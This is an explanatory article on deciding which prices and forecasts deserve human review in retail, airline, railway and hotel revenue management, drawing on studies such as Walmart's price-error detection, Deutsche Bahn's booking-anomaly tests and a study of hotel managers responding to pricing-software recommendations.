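A price that is too low attracts buyers, so the loss grows with every sale, whereas a price that is too high drives buyers away and usually loses the retailer no more than the profit it would have made at the right price. If each of the two cartridge errors would last one day, a retailer following the cost rule would review the $4 price at about one-fiftieth of the probability needed for the $80 price.

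The difference between the losses from a low price and a high price shrinks if the high price goes unnoticed. A rush of orders soon draws attention to a $4 cartridge, but a product that sells slowly at $80 may just look unpopular. After 53 days, the loss at $80 would exceed $3,600. Hotels and airlines have less time to discover that a price is too high, because they can't sell a room after the night has passed or a seat after the flight has left.

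Shewhart recognised that the most economical limits would not generally be the same distance above and below the expected value, but he used equal distances because engineers rarely knew the distribution well enough to do better. A retailer has less reason to use equal distances, because it can at least estimate the profit on a sale.

Ramakrishnan and Li estimate possible loss by multiplying a loss per unit by the number of units in stock. They calculate the loss per unit differently for each kind of error. When a price is too low, the loss per unit is the largest gap between the price and the item's other main figures, such as its cost and average past price. When a price is too high, the loss per unit is the lowest of the main figures. The system then takes the larger of the two results.

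Suppose the retailer has 500 cartridges, and both the average past price and a competitor's price are $40. The formulas give a possible loss of $18,000 for the $4 error and $20,000 for the $80 error. The $80 error therefore ranks as the slightly larger risk, although it loses far less money each day. It ranks higher because the second formula counts lost revenue instead of lost profit, and because both formulas assume that the error affects the entire stock. Ramakrishnan and Li presented the formulas as estimates. The formulas are useful for separating large risks from trivial ones, but less suitable for comparing a price that is too low with one that is too high.

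### Holding a price or flagging it live

A firm that decides to review a new price also has to decide what customers should see in the meantime. Let W be the hourly loss if a wrong price stays live, and K the hourly loss if a hold keeps the old price in place when the new one is right. A hold is better if:

p × W > (1 − p) × K

The firm should hold a price when p, the probability that it is wrong, is greater than K / (K + W), where K is the daily loss from holding a correct price and W is the daily loss from releasing a wrong one. Suppose the $4 price might be a planned promotion, and delaying it would cost the firm $400 a day. The price loses $3,600 a day if it is wrong, so the firm should hold it when the probability of an error is above 10%. For the $80 price, the supplier may really have doubled its cost to $56. A hold would then keep the cartridge on sale at $40, losing $16 on each of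 ten sales a day, or $160. The $80 price loses only $68 a day if it is wrong, so the firm should hold it only when the probability of an error is above about 70%. A single threshold would therefore stop too few prices like the $4 one or too many like the $80 one.

Waiting time is not in the formula because both losses grow with it, but leaving it out is valid only if they grow at a steady rate. A popular item can sell out at a wrong price before anyone opens the case, and Walmart's daily flags typically took one to two weeks to resolve. A hold is therefore easier to justify for items that sell faster.

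Whether the firm can undo the sales also matters. A shop that has not yet shipped an order can cancel it, though this annoys customers, so the loss is smaller than the price gap suggests. A shop cannot take back a download code, so even a short delay before review may be too long for a product like that.

One disadvantage of holds is that the test has to finish before the price goes live. Walmart needed an answer in less than a millisecond. Its more accurate model, a random forest, took about 216 milliseconds per item and caught 94% of the errors in the test data with a precision of 94%. A simpler model took 0.09 milliseconds but caught only 23%, with a precision of 29%. Walmart used the simpler model for holds, with a threshold that favoured precision, and kept the random forest for its daily job.

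A hold also needs someone to release it. Ramakrishnan and Li report that staff did not thoroughly review the alerts from Walmart's holds, and that only some of the alerts led to a corrected price.

### Round numbers and habit

Firms do not seem to set thresholds with formal models. Hoang and Quick interviewed staff of the US Department of Defense and its contractors, who had to explain cost overruns and delays above a set size. None used a formal model. They set thresholds from experience or copied them from earlier contracts. In 1967, Koehler described 10% as the usual cut-off in accounting, and the handbook entry *Reduce Investigation Levels* suggests a minimum such as $10,000. A hotel that requires approval for any price change above 5% probably chose that threshold in a similar way.

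This is a fair description of practice, but a round number can still be a good threshold. Shewhart also chose one, three standard deviations, because he thought a single value should work for nearly all products, even though he knew the best limits differed among them. Later evidence supports him to some extent. According to Gribbin, Magee simulated seven rules for investigating cost variances in 1976, and Kaplan's model did best among those a manager could use, but a simple rule of investigating costs more than two standard deviations above the standard did nearly as well. Magee concluded in *A Simulation Analysis of Alternative Cost Variance Investigation Models* (1976) that a manager concerned with all costs could well prefer a less complex rule.

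Koehler compared the 10% cut-off with several statistical rules on 1,000 invented performances of a single task, and all the statistical rules did better. A percentage threshold doesn't adjust for how much a figure normally varies, whereas a threshold of two or three standard deviations does. A 10% change is unusual for a product whose price rarely moves but routine for one that follows a volatile market.

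A threshold that seems to be set by habit may also reflect a conflict of interest. Magee noted that a manager judged on operating results, or on how often costs stay within budget, may have good reason to prefer a crude rule. A pricing team judged on precision would have a similar reason to set its threshold too high, because missed errors would not count against it.

A firm can use the cost rule to check a threshold it has inherited. If an investigation costs $40, a threshold of $10,000 makes sense only if fewer than one in 250 investigations of cases just below it would save the full amount. The firm can test this by investigating a few hundred of those cases. If the savings exceed the cost of the investigations, the threshold is too high.

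## Airlines and railways: reviewing departures

An airline analyst usually reviews a departure, such as next Friday's morning flight to Seattle, and its demand forecast. Analysts seldom review a single ticket price, because the forecast affects the price through several steps, and a fare that looks odd on its own can be right.

### From forecast to fare

An airline sells the same economy seat at many prices. Each price belongs to a fare class, which combines a fare with conditions such as a minimum stay or no refund. *Managing Airfares Under Competition* (2023) gives the example of a return trip from Austin to Seattle in June 2020. American, Delta and United had almost identical lists of 25 economy classes for the trip, and each list started at $168. Airlines normally match each other's lowest fares. An airline can therefore have ordinary fares and still lose money by selling the wrong classes.

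The revenue management system chooses which classes to sell by calculating a bid price, the lowest fare worth accepting for a seat now. Suppose a flight has one seat left and the fares are $168, $210, $260 and $400. If there is a 40% chance that someone will pay $400 before departure, keeping the seat is worth $160, ignoring the chance of a cheaper sale later. The bid price is then $160, so all four classes are on sale. An analyst who hears about a trade fair raises the demand forecast, which increases the chance to 60% and the bid price to $240. The two cheapest classes close, and the lowest fare on sale rises from $168 to $260 without anyone changing a fare.

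Connecting flights complicate this because a passenger's fare has to cover the bid price of every leg (each non-stop part of the journey). Gallacher, in the trade magazine *Airline Business* in the mid-1990s, gives the example of a flight from Oslo to Copenhagen. A passenger going on to New York may get a discount on that flight while a passenger going on to Seattle does not, because the Seattle flight has a higher bid price. A reviewer who looked only at the Oslo flight would have trouble explaining the difference.

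### What analysts can change

One established airline with a large network controls ticket sales for more than 6,000 departures a day. Researchers studied its analysts while it replaced its revenue management system. One researcher worked there as an analyst for three months and then spent over a year observing the IT department. The team also interviewed four analysts, who had between 2 and 16 years of experience. This is a small sample from a single company, but it gives an unusually detailed picture of the job. The analysts could intervene at every stage:

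| Stage | What an analyst can do |
|---|---|
| Fares | Enter a fare for each class and route |
| Forecast for a new route | Choose a similar route whose sales data the system uses at first |
| Demand forecast | Mark a holiday or trade fair, change the seasonal pattern, or raise or lower the baseline |
| Bid price | Add an amount, multiply by a factor, or set an upper or lower limit |
| Fare adjustment | Change the correction the system makes for customers who would have paid more but choose a cheaper class |
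| Overbooking | Change how many tickets to sell beyond the number of seats |
| Ticket sales | Limit a class on one leg, or confirm bookings from the waiting list |
| Past data | Exclude bookings distorted by a strike or bad weather |

A change at a later stage can cancel one made earlier. Under the old system, one department handled fares and forecasts, and another handled everything from bid prices to ticket sales. The second department made the final decisions but could not see the forecasts in detail. When its analysts noticed that the wrong classes were on sale, they often could not correct the problem at its source. They had to ask the forecasting department to look for the cause, and the forecasters did not always understand the bid-price settings.

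Under the new system, some analysts became responsible for markets, including fares and customers' willingness to pay, and others for legs, including the volume of demand and the bid prices. Leg analysts could now check a suspicious forecast themselves. But one journey can use several legs and one leg can serve many journeys, so each group still had to consult several people in the other. Some leg analysts complained that they were responsible for a leg's revenue but couldn't change the forecast of customers' choices. *Organizational Structure and Pricing* (Hortaçsu, Natan and colleagues, 2021), a study of a large US airline, raises a similar concern that involving several departments in a decision may lead to coordination failures.

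The airline employed the same number of analysts after the change. Some of its experts expected the better software to eventually reduce manual adjustments. The researchers doubted this because the airline employs analysts to find flaws in the system, and those analysts have become very good at it.

### Why analysts can rarely tell whether a change helped

The forecasting analysts said it was hard to judge whether a forecast was correct or how the system would react if they changed it. They could hardly check the result afterwards either, because they did not know what would have happened without the change. FLYR, which sells a competing system, similarly says that with typical revenue management software, analysts raise or lower the expected demand, the software calculates prices later, and the analysts don't know what effect they had.

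Suppose the analyst who heard about the trade fair raises the forecast for a larger flight, and the flight leaves with ten empty seats. At $168 each, those seats could have brought in $1,680. But 20 passengers may have paid $260 instead of $168, which adds $1,840. If both are true, the change earned the airline $160. If only eight more people would have bought the $168 fare, the gain is $496. If some of the 20 would have found that fare sold out anyway, the change may have lost money. The booking records do not contain any of these numbers.

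Booking records capture only part of demand. When the system closes a cheap class, some customers buy a more expensive ticket and others leave without buying. The airline has to estimate how many left, both to make the next forecast and to judge the last one.

Simulations avoid this problem because the researcher sets the demand. An experiment on live flights could also provide a comparison, but Rennie and colleagues note that experimenting with a live revenue management system carries significant risks.

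### The critical flight

Airlines direct analysts to critical flights, where a wrong forecast would be expensive. Most of these are likely to fill up. If a plane will leave half empty whatever the airline does, an extra passenger displaces nobody, the bid price is close to zero, and a forecast that is 10% too high or too low hardly changes which classes are on sale. On a nearly full flight, the same error can lead the airline to sell the last seats too cheaply or hold them for business travellers who never come.

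American Airlines first tried to manage every flight by hand. After the United States deregulated air travel in 1978, American began selling discounted seats to leisure travellers, with conditions that kept business travellers on the full fare. It hired hundreds of analysts to decide, starting a year before departure, how many seats to sell in each class. They struggled, Yon explains in *Marketplace Engineers at Work*, because by the mid-1980s each flight had at least three classes in coach, as well as first class, and passengers at the Dallas hub could connect to more than 30 other flights. An analyst who filled a Los Angeles–Dallas flight with full-fare passengers might turn away a discount passenger continuing to Miami whose whole trip would have earned the airline more.

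American's automated system, DINAMO, was fully operational in 1988. *Yield Management at American Airlines* (Smith, Leimkuhler and Darrow, 1992) describes how the company split the task into three smaller ones: overbooking, the allocation of discounted seats, and the choice between local and connecting passengers. American estimated the benefit at $1.4 billion over three years. Automation also let a single fault affect many flights at once. Gallacher reports that a brief malfunction in 1988 cost American $50 million, about a tenth of the average yearly benefit. One airline's revenue manager commented that American at least knew it had a problem.

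In the 1990s, the Scandinavian airline SAS selected critical flights automatically, though to save computing costs rather than analysts' time. Its new system for managing whole journeys was expensive to run, so SAS used it for only about 10% of flights. Another program chose these in advance from flights that were usually full and carried many connecting passengers. Small airlines could do something similar cheaply, and the same issue of *Airline Business* recommended exception reports and simple checks, such as whether passengers were booking closer to departure.

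Concentrating on critical flights pays only if analysts improve the forecasts. In 2007, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues proposed measuring this by comparing forecast accuracy before and after analysts' changes. Rennie and colleagues summarise the result as showing that an airline can earn significantly more if its analysts reliably improve forecasts for critical flights.

Zeni described an attempt in 2003 to measure the analysts' contribution at US Airways. Rennie and colleagues report that analysts accounted for about 3% of the additional revenue earned during the study, which is far less than 3% of the airline's total revenue. Bacon, in *Man vs machine on the battlefield of airline revenue management*, puts the gain from a sophisticated revenue management system at 5% of revenue or more. If the additional revenue at US Airways was a gain of this kind, the analysts contributed 3% of 5%, or about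 0.15% of revenue. This is only a rough interpretation, because Rennie and colleagues don't specify the baseline.

The difference matters when deciding how many analysts to employ. Bacon suggests that a group of 50 analysts at a large airline could be responsible for $1 billion to $2 billion a year, or $20 million to $40 million each. Bacon credits them with the system's entire gain because it needs skilled people to maintain it and intervene. If they added only 3% of that gain, the figure would be $0.6 million to $1.2 million each. That would still probably cover an analyst's salary several times over, but it is weaker support for Bacon's "Give these guys a raise!"

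### Finding an unusual booking pattern

Analysts can mark a holiday in advance, but they also need to find events they haven't heard about. In *Demand change detection in airline revenue management*, Gatti Pinheiro lists concerts, conferences, schedule changes and a competitor's entry or exit as frequent causes of sudden changes in demand on a few flights. Airlines typically detect these changes with "relatively simplistic alerting mechanisms". A simple alert might compare today's bookings with those at the same point last year.

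Rennie and colleagues developed a test that examines the whole booking pattern. They plot each departure as a curve of how many seats had been sold by each point in the booking period. The test then works in five steps.

1. It completes the curves of departures that are still on sale by extrapolating from their bookings so far.
2. At each point in time, it works out the share of departures with no more bookings than the one under test, and the share with more. The smaller share is the departure's depth at that point. The third-lowest of 100 departures has a depth of 0.03, and one in the middle has a depth of 0.5.
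3. It averages these values over the booking period to get the functional depth of the curve. Longer intervals count for more, and so do times when departures normally differ widely.
4. It calculates a threshold and flags every curve whose depth is at or below it.
5. It removes the flagged curves, recalculates the depths of the others and repeats the test until it finds no more.

The third step can catch a departure whose booking curve has an odd shape even if its total bookings are normal. For example, a group may book seats on a train very early, with few other bookings afterwards. The curve is then among the highest at first and among the lowest later, so its depth is low for most of the period. A check of total bookings on a single date could miss this departure if its curve was near the middle on that date. The fifth step reduces masking, in which some outliers hide others.

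The threshold is harder to calculate. Ideally, it would flag 1% of departures when demand was normal for all of them, but the airline does not know which past departures were normal. The test therefore uses bootstrapping, drawing 1,000 new samples at random from the existing data. It draws the deepest curves most often, so that unusual ones are rarely included, and adds a little random variation to each curve. It then calculates the depth below which the lowest 1% of each sample falls and uses the median of these depths as the threshold. This is less arbitrary than choosing a percentage change by hand, although someone still had to choose the 1%.

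### Testing it on simulated demand

Rennie and colleagues simulated a service with 200 seats, fares from $175 to $400 and an average of 240 potential customers. They made 5% of departures unusual by raising or lowering that average by 12.5% or 25%. They scored each test by averaging the share of unusual departures it flagged and the share of normal departures it did not flag, so a perfect test scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

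All the tests did badly at the start, when there were few bookings to compare. The booking period had 30 intervals, and from about 21 intervals before departure the scores of the tests based on functional depth rose quickly towards 1, while the best of the simpler methods improved only slightly. Extrapolating the curves helped most between 20 and 10 intervals before departure, when analysts still had time to act. The new test detected all four sizes of change about equally well. It did only slightly worse with changes of 10%, but its score never got much above 0.75 for changes of 5%, and it was close to guessing for changes of 1%.

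Because unusual departures are rare, even a test with a score of 0.95 can produce about as many false alarms as correct flags.

The simpler tests also had more trouble detecting a rise in demand than a fall. Bookings fall when demand does, but when demand rises, the system may already have closed the cheap classes, so some of the extra customers never appear in the data. Functional depth largely avoids this problem if the departure looked unusual before the classes closed.

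The simulation then compared revenue under the wrong forecast with revenue under the correct one. It used two common rules for deciding how many seats to keep for higher fares. EMSRb is the older rule, and EMSRb-MR allows for customers who choose the cheapest class on sale. The table shows how much correcting the forecast changed revenue.

| Rule and forecast demand | Demand 25% below forecast | 12.5% below | 12.5% above | 25% above |
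|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| EMSRb, average | +7.5% | +3.6% | −2.5% | −4.2% |
| EMSRb-MR, average | +6.9% | +4.4% | +3.3% | +7.4% |
| EMSRb-MR, demand 90% of seats | +2.3% | +1.3% | +0.4% | +2.9% |
| EMSRb-MR, demand 150% of seats | +16.2% | +7.7% | +5.0% | +9.5% |

The last two rows support the idea of a critical flight, because correcting the same percentage error is worth much more when demand is high relative to the number of seats.

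The first row shows that, with EMSRb, raising a forecast that is too low loses money, even though the new forecast is correct. EMSRb tends to keep too many seats for high fares, and a low forecast partly offsets this. Correcting the forecast removes the offset, so more seats go unsold. This is another reason why a more accurate forecast is not enough to show that an analyst's change helped.

These percentages apply only to departures with unusual demand. The four average gains with EMSRb-MR have a mean of 5.5%. If 5% of departures are unusual and all departures earn about the same, the gain over the whole schedule is about 0.3%. Even this assumes that the correct forecast is in place from the start. Rennie and colleagues also simulated corrections made after a flag and found that the gain peaked early in the booking period. However, they assumed that analysts always made the right correction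 and never acted on a false alarm.

### From 66 flags to a ranked list

Deutsche Bahn, Germany's main railway company, supplied 1,387 real booking patterns for one daily departure on a single leg, each covering the last 91 days before the train left. Rennie and colleagues first removed the normal differences between days of the week and allowed for trains that had gone on sale late because of timetable changes. The test then flagged 66 patterns, just under 5%.

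Thirty of the 66 flagged departures fell on known holidays or events. A list of holidays would not have found the other 36. Deutsche Bahn's experts reviewed the results afterwards and concluded that most of the flagged departures would have benefited from a correction. This is encouraging evidence about precision, but it doesn't show how many of the 1,321 unflagged departures also needed one.

The experts thought 5% was a suitable proportion to flag. But staff have time to adjust less than 1% of forecasts, or at most 13 of these departures.

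The gap is clearer for a whole network. Suppose an airline has 6,000 departures a day, each on sale for a year, and 50 analysts. Each analyst would be responsible for about 44,000 open departures. Reviewing 1% of them at five minutes each would take about 37 hours, or most of a working week. Reviewing 5% would take more than four weeks, and many of the flights would depart before the review was finished.

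Rennie and colleagues responded in their later paper with a ranked alert list. They also wanted to combine information across legs, because only 7% of Deutsche Bahn's long-distance passengers in November 2019 travelled on a single leg, and almost half travelled on five or more. A football match in one city can therefore cause a small rise in demand on several legs, without any one leg looking very unusual.

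Within each group of similar legs, the method measures how far a departure's depth falls below the threshold on each leg, as a share of the threshold. It then adds up these shares, ignoring legs where the departure is normal. If the threshold is 0.10 on every leg, a train with depths of 0.04, 0.05, 0.08 and 0.12 on four legs scores 0.6 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0 = 1.3. Another train with a depth of 0.01 on one leg and normal bookings on the others scores 0.9. The first train ranks higher because it is unusual on more legs, although the second has the most extreme result on a single leg.

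A statistical model of extreme values converts each total into a severity between 0 and 1. A severity of 0.98 means that about 98% of flagged departures should have a lower total. An analyst could easily misread it as a 98% chance that the departure has a real problem.

In simulations with five unusual departures among 500, the first departure on the list was almost always one of the five. On four real Deutsche Bahn legs, the method flagged 40 departures, or 11%. The list was still too long for the staff even when several legs were analysed together, but the ranking let them start with the cases most likely to matter. Known events or holidays explained 23 of the 40, and seven of the top ten. For one of the others, Deutsche Bahn had already stopped sales on several legs.

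Severity still does not show how much money is at stake. A large surge on a cheap, half-empty train could rank above a smaller one on an expensive, nearly full train. Under the capacity rule, the second train would come first if a correction there was likely to save more. Rennie and colleagues suggest adding average fares or potential revenue loss to the list. They also suggest letting analysts mark which alerts were useful, so software can learn to filter out false alarms.

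An analyst who accepts an alert must also decide which journeys' forecasts to change, because the bookings on a leg don't show where its passengers are going. Rennie and colleagues simulated three choices, again assuming that analysts acted before sales opened. A cautious analyst changed only the forecasts for single-leg journeys on affected legs. An aggressive one changed the forecasts for every journey that used an affected leg. A third changed the forecasts for the single-leg journeys and the longest journey in the group, which was usually the most popular.

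When the extra demand was for the longest journey, the third choice earned 87% of the additional revenue that perfect knowledge would have produced. The aggressive choice earned less than doing nothing when the change affected only a single-leg journey, because it also changed forecasts that had been correct. An analyst responding to a correct flag can therefore make the result worse by applying the correction too widely.

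### When every departure is an exception

All these tests rely on most departures being normal. In 2020, COVID-19 and the travel bans that followed caused demand to collapse across whole networks. A test that compared current bookings with those from 2019 would have flagged almost every flight. Ranking the flags would not have helped much, because the flights all had the same problem and there were too many to correct one at a time. Airlines needed new forecasts for their whole networks.

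A test that compares recent departures with each other has the opposite weakness, because it can miss a collapse in bookings that affects many flights. Suppose bookings have collapsed on ten of 100 comparable flights. Those flights have the ten lowest curves, and their depth is at most 0.10. Once bookings have collapsed on 50, the fullest of those flights has a depth of 0.50, the highest possible, and looks typical. If bookings collapse on 90, the ten normal flights become the outliers. The number of flags could therefore return to an ordinary level while the forecasts were still badly wrong, and the problem might go unnoticed unless someone was also watching total bookings.

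SAS was replacing its forecasting system when the travel bans began, and could not fall back on the old one. According to Amadeus, which supplied the new system, SAS responded by creating a model that automatically adjusts the forecasts for all departure dates using the latest sales. SAS expected this to improve forecast accuracy by 10–15% in the long run and total revenue by about 1%. These estimates appeared on the supplier's website and were made before bookings had settled, so they are weaker evidence than a measured result.

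A model that reacts quickly to recent sales saves analysts from correcting thousands of forecasts by hand. But it may also react to short-lived events. If a concert fills this weekend's flights, the model should not raise the forecast for every later weekend. An analyst can still help by recognising which changes are temporary.

Bookings from a crisis also remain in the data after it ends. In *How Airlines Keep Demand Forecasts Accurate in Turbulent Times*, Jander, who works for the revenue management software company PROS, recommends censoring disruptive data and adjusting the forecast manually. Excluding a few days is reasonable after a strike, because the system still has plenty of normal data. After a year of unusual bookings, excluding them all would leave the airline with forecasts based on how people travelled before the crisis, while including them all could lead it to expect empty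 planes and sell seats too cheaply as passengers returned. The airline therefore has to judge which changes in travel will last.

### Letting AI take over the corrections

American Airlines now sees a role for AI in revenue management. In *American Airlines Sees AI Unlocking Revenue Management Opportunities*, Ranson quotes one of the airline's executives saying it files "an uncountable number of fares three times a day".

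Some airlines have also tried to automate the analysts' corrections. Bacon describes experiments in which machine learning software is trained to copy experienced analysts' interventions. This could apply a good analyst's knowledge to many more departures, including those nobody has time to review. For example, the software might learn that analysts usually raise the forecast when bookings for a trade fair start early.

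It is hard to choose which interventions software should copy, because airlines have records of what analysts changed but usually not of whether the changes increased revenue. If analysts tend to raise forecasts too much before holidays, software trained on their decisions will learn to do the same, and can repeat the mistake on every flight. Training it to increase revenue instead would require a good estimate of what each flight would have earned without the change, which analysts also lack.

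## Hotels: reviewing nights

A hotel's revenue manager reviews future nights, such as the second Saturday in July. Demand can differ sharply from one night to the next, so each night needs its own price. Most hotels also price each room type separately. Neighbouring nights affect each other, as connecting flights do at an airline. A guest who books only the Saturday may take the last room that someone else wanted from Friday to Monday.

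Even a small hotel has many of these prices. Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner (2023), in *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied nine hotels with about 50 rooms each. Their data contain nearly six million daily observations over about 14 months, or an average of roughly 1,500 prices per hotel per day.

### Automating the average Tuesday

In the hotel trade, "manage by exception" means that software prices the ordinary nights while people study the busy or unusual ones. The software company Duetto argues in *How Automations Helps Revenue Teams Manage By Exception*, an article on Hospitality Net, that a manager has little to add in parts of the year when one Tuesday looks much like the next. The software can set a separate price for each combination of room type and customer type, for every night up to a year ahead. With six room types and four customer types, that makes 8,760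 prices.

A hotel's exception is therefore often a valuable night, whereas a retailer's is a suspicious price. Reviewers check New Year's Eve every year, even if its forecast is excellent. This makes sense because a mistake on a full night costs more, as it does on an airline's critical flight. But small mistakes on ordinary nights can add up to just as much. Suppose a hotel charges £3 too little on 250 ordinary nights and sells 60 rooms on each. It loses £45,000 a year, assuming the guests would have paid the extra £3. If it charged £40 too little for 100 rooms on each of ten busy nights, it would lose £40,000.

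Duetto says hotels should automate prices only after finding the forecasts and recommendations accurate. A manager who then stops reviewing Tuesday nights can't easily tell if the forecasts and recommendations for those nights become less accurate.

### How one product decides when to ask

Prostay's *Automated pricing with Autopilot*, a guide last checked in August 2026, describes the settings of one hotel pricing product in detail. The hotel enters a base rate for each room type, along with a floor and a ceiling. It then switches on "strategies", each of which changes the rate for a different reason:

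| Strategy | Trigger | Default change |
|---|---|---|
| Occupancy | Night more than 85% full, or less than 40% | +10% or −8% |
| Lead time | Early booking (30-day setting), or last 3 days | −12% or −15% |
| Day of week | Friday and Saturday, or quieter nights | +15% or −5% |
| Season | Dates marked as peak or off-peak | +25% or −15% |
| Booking pace | Bookings at 110% of last year's level, or 80% | 7% |

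The guide also describes a strategy that follows the average rate of up to ten competitors, but one of its screenshots labels the strategy "Coming Soon".

The changes multiply, so a £100 room on a peak-season Saturday when the hotel is 90% full would go up to £158 (100 × 1.25 × 1.15 × 1.10). If the ceiling is £140, the rate stops there. The hotel also limits how much the rate can change each day, to 5%, 15% (the default) or 25%. If the rate rises as fast as the default allows, it reaches £115 on the first day, £132 on the second and £140 on the third.

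Autopilot runs on a schedule, and a manager can also start a run with a button. Whether it asks for approval depends on the strategy. Under "Auto-Apply" it changes the rate and records the change in a log. Under "Suggest Only" it puts the change in a queue, where the manager can accept it, reject it or enter another figure. In the guide's example, only the day-of-week strategy applies its changes automatically, so a 15% increase on every Friday can go live without approval, while an 8% cut for one quiet Tuesday has to wait for it. The hotel chooses which reasons for a change it trusts enough to skip approval, and the size of the change matters only for the limits.

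Each suggestion comes with a reason and an estimate of its effect on revenue. According to the guide, this estimate is negative for a price cut even when the cut is a good idea. If a hotel lowers a £100 rate to £85 and fills eight rooms that would have stayed empty, the estimate leaves out the extra £680 those rooms bring in. A manager who reviewed suggestions by estimated revenue would tend to accept increases and reject cuts.

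The queue also has an "Accept All Pending" button, which accepts every waiting suggestion, including those on pages the manager hasn't opened. If the manager does nothing, the old rate stays in place until the night has passed.

### The £20 or 5% rule

Another way to decide when to ask is by the size of the change. Hospitality Net's *AI Tools in Revenue Management Are Co-Pilots, Not Autopilots*, by the hotel technology consultant Terence Ronson, recommends that a named revenue manager review the underlying data before approving any change above a set threshold, "for example, £20 or 5%". Ronson doesn't explain the choice of figures or say which applies when they differ. The choice matters a great deal for a cheap room:

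| | £90 room | £400 room |
|---|---:|---:|
| 5% of the rate | £4.50 | £20 |
| New rates that need no review under a 5% limit | £85.50 to £94.50 | £380 to £420 |
| New rates that need no review under a £20 limit | £70 to £110 | £380 to £420 |

The 5% limit is stricter than the £20 limit for rooms under £400 and looser for rooms above that price. If a hotel uses only the £20 limit, the software can cut the price of the £90 room by 22% without review. If the hotel reviews changes that exceed either limit, the manager will have many changes to check. All the default changes in Prostay's product are larger than 5%, except the midweek discount, which is exactly 5%. In the nine hotels that Garcia and colleagues studied, the average price change was also about 5%.

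Neither limit accounts for how many rooms are affected. A £4 mistake on 280 rooms at £90 could cost £1,120 a night without needing review, while a £21 mistake on a single £400 suite would need it.

Because the rule checks each change separately, it can also miss a series of small ones. Cloudbeds' *How to use the AI Autopilot feature* describes software that can publish new rates as often as every hour. Eight cuts of 4% would take the £90 room to £65 and the £400 room to £289, possibly within a working day, without any cut exceeding either limit. The hotel could prevent this by measuring each change from the last rate a person approved.

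Ronson's own example shows the limits of requiring approval. The software recommended cutting weekend rates by £35 at a 280-room hotel because bookings were slowing. It had missed a conference added to the city's calendar two days earlier, after the software's last data update. The revenue manager accepted the cut without checking the data, and the weekend closed well below expectations. She had already approved this change, so a threshold would have helped only if it had made her look more carefully.

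### Managers who adjust late

At the nine hotels Garcia and colleagues studied, a manager had to approve every price change. An outside company's software recommended a price for each room type and date, and the manager could accept the recommendation or enter a different price. Eight of the hotels were in resorts and one was in a city. Because the hotels were family-run, their managers spent most of the week on work unrelated to pricing.

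The recommended price for a given room and date changed about once every seven days, but managers changed the price only about once every 35 days. A hotel with 1,500 prices would get roughly 210 new recommendations a day, and spending 30 seconds on each would take an hour and three-quarters. *On the strategic interaction of AI advisors and human managers*, the University of Salzburg's summary of the study, attributes the managers' difficulty to the "sheer volume" of recommendations.

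Managers were more likely to act when the recommendation had changed a lot, but still not quickly. The chance of a new price on any given day was below 1% if the recommendation hadn't moved since the last price change, and a little over 11% if it had moved by more than 10%. When managers changed a price, they copied the recommendation exactly about 84% of the time, and 95% of the time after a move of more than 10%. These figures cover cases where the price had started equal to the recommendation. Across all the data, the average hotel copied the recommendation in about two-thirds of its price changes.

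Garcia and colleagues explain this with a model in which a wrong price costs the hotel:

loss = η × (p − p*)²

Here p is the price charged, p* is the best price, and η measures how expensive mistakes are. Prices are in percentage changes from the last price, and the best price has three parts:

p* = x + y + z

The software knows x. The manager can find out y and z, but only with some effort. The manager's decision has three steps:

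1. The manager sees the current price and the recommendation, which takes no effort.
2. The manager either leaves the price alone or spends some attention on it and learns y.
3. A manager who has paid attention then either copies the recommendation or thinks harder, learns z and types in a price.

The company that makes the software also wants the hotel to earn more, because it advertises its customers' results. But it doesn't have to spend the manager's time, so it wants more frequent price changes than the manager does. Since managers respond to large changes, it has a reason to exaggerate the changes it recommends.

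In the model, the software recommends a price change of x/λ when its information justifies a change of x. A λ of 1 means no exaggeration, and the estimate for all nine hotels together was 0.83. If the software's information justifies a 10% increase, it recommends about 12%. Suppose the room costs £100 and the manager has nothing to add. Copying the recommendation makes the price £2 too high, while ignoring it leaves the price £10 too low. Because the loss grows with the square of the error, the loss from ignoring the recommendation is 25 times as large. A modest exaggeration can therefore reduce losses if it gets the manager to act. A larger one would prompt more changes but also make each copied price less accurate, which limits the exaggeration.

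The researchers didn't have access to the algorithm, so they inferred the exaggeration from how managers behaved. When managers typed in their own prices, they moved them by only about 0.72% for every 1% change in the recommendation, as if they were discounting it. They copied big changes more often than small ones, which would be odd if they simply distrusted big changes. The estimate of 0.83 depends on the model, which assumes that the software exaggerates every change by the same factor and that managers know the factor.

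Garcia and colleagues then used the model to estimate what would happen if the software set the prices itself. The table shows the hotels with the largest, middle and smallest gains. For each hotel, 100 is the loss it would suffer if it never changed its prices.

| Hotel | Manager decides, with recommendations | Software decides, still exaggerating | Software decides, no exaggeration |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
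| G | 96.8 | 67.3 | 64.3 |
| D | 97.0 | 85.1 | 83.5 |
| A | 99.1 | 96.1 | 96.1 |

The managers avoided only 1% to 3% of the loss from wrong prices, while the software would have avoided 4% to 36%. That loss may be a small part of a hotel's revenue. If never changing its prices would cost hotel G £50,000 a year, it would lose £48,400 with its manager deciding and £32,150 with the software.

About 80% of the gain comes from changing prices more often, and only 10% from ending the exaggeration. The software outperforms the managers even though it has less information. The information it uses explains about 36% of the variation in the best price at hotel G and 4% at hotel A. The managers could in principle discover the rest, but they rarely had time to.

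Nobody has checked the estimate by running these nine hotels without their managers. A full-time revenue manager at a large chain might also respond much faster than someone running a family hotel. The study is evidence against asking a person to approve every price, which exception review is meant to avoid, but it doesn't show that software should decide everything. Garcia and colleagues mention a compromise that some companies offer, in which the software changes prices within an agreed range but needs approval to go outside it.

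### Prices that nobody looked at

An unchanged price can mean that a manager considered the night and kept the price, or that nobody looked. The price history is the same in both cases, and a rule based on the size of a change, such as the 5% rule, can't be used to distinguish them because there is no change to measure.

Suppose that in March, a hotel sets a sensible price of £120 for a night in July. In April, the city announces a festival, and the software recommends £150. The manager doesn't open the system for three weeks, during which ten guests book at £120. If they would have paid £150, the hotel has lost £300.

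A hotel can look for these cases by comparing the current price with the current recommendation and multiplying the gap by the number of unsold rooms. It can also record when someone last looked at each night, even if they changed nothing. The comparison fails if the software has no data about the festival, because both figures will still be £120 and only an unusual booking pattern would reveal the problem.

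Prices can still go stale under automatic publishing. In Cloudbeds' product, when a manager accepts a recommendation or types in a price, the room's rate for that night locks, and the software can't change it until someone unlocks it. This protects deliberate decisions. But if a manager accepts a rate in February for a night in July, that rate may stop matching demand while the software keeps adjusting the rates nobody has checked.

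The product also blocks price changes smaller than an amount the hotel chooses. Suppose that amount is £5, a room costs £92 and the manager raises the floor to £95. The correction is only £3, so the software blocks it and the room stays on sale below the floor.

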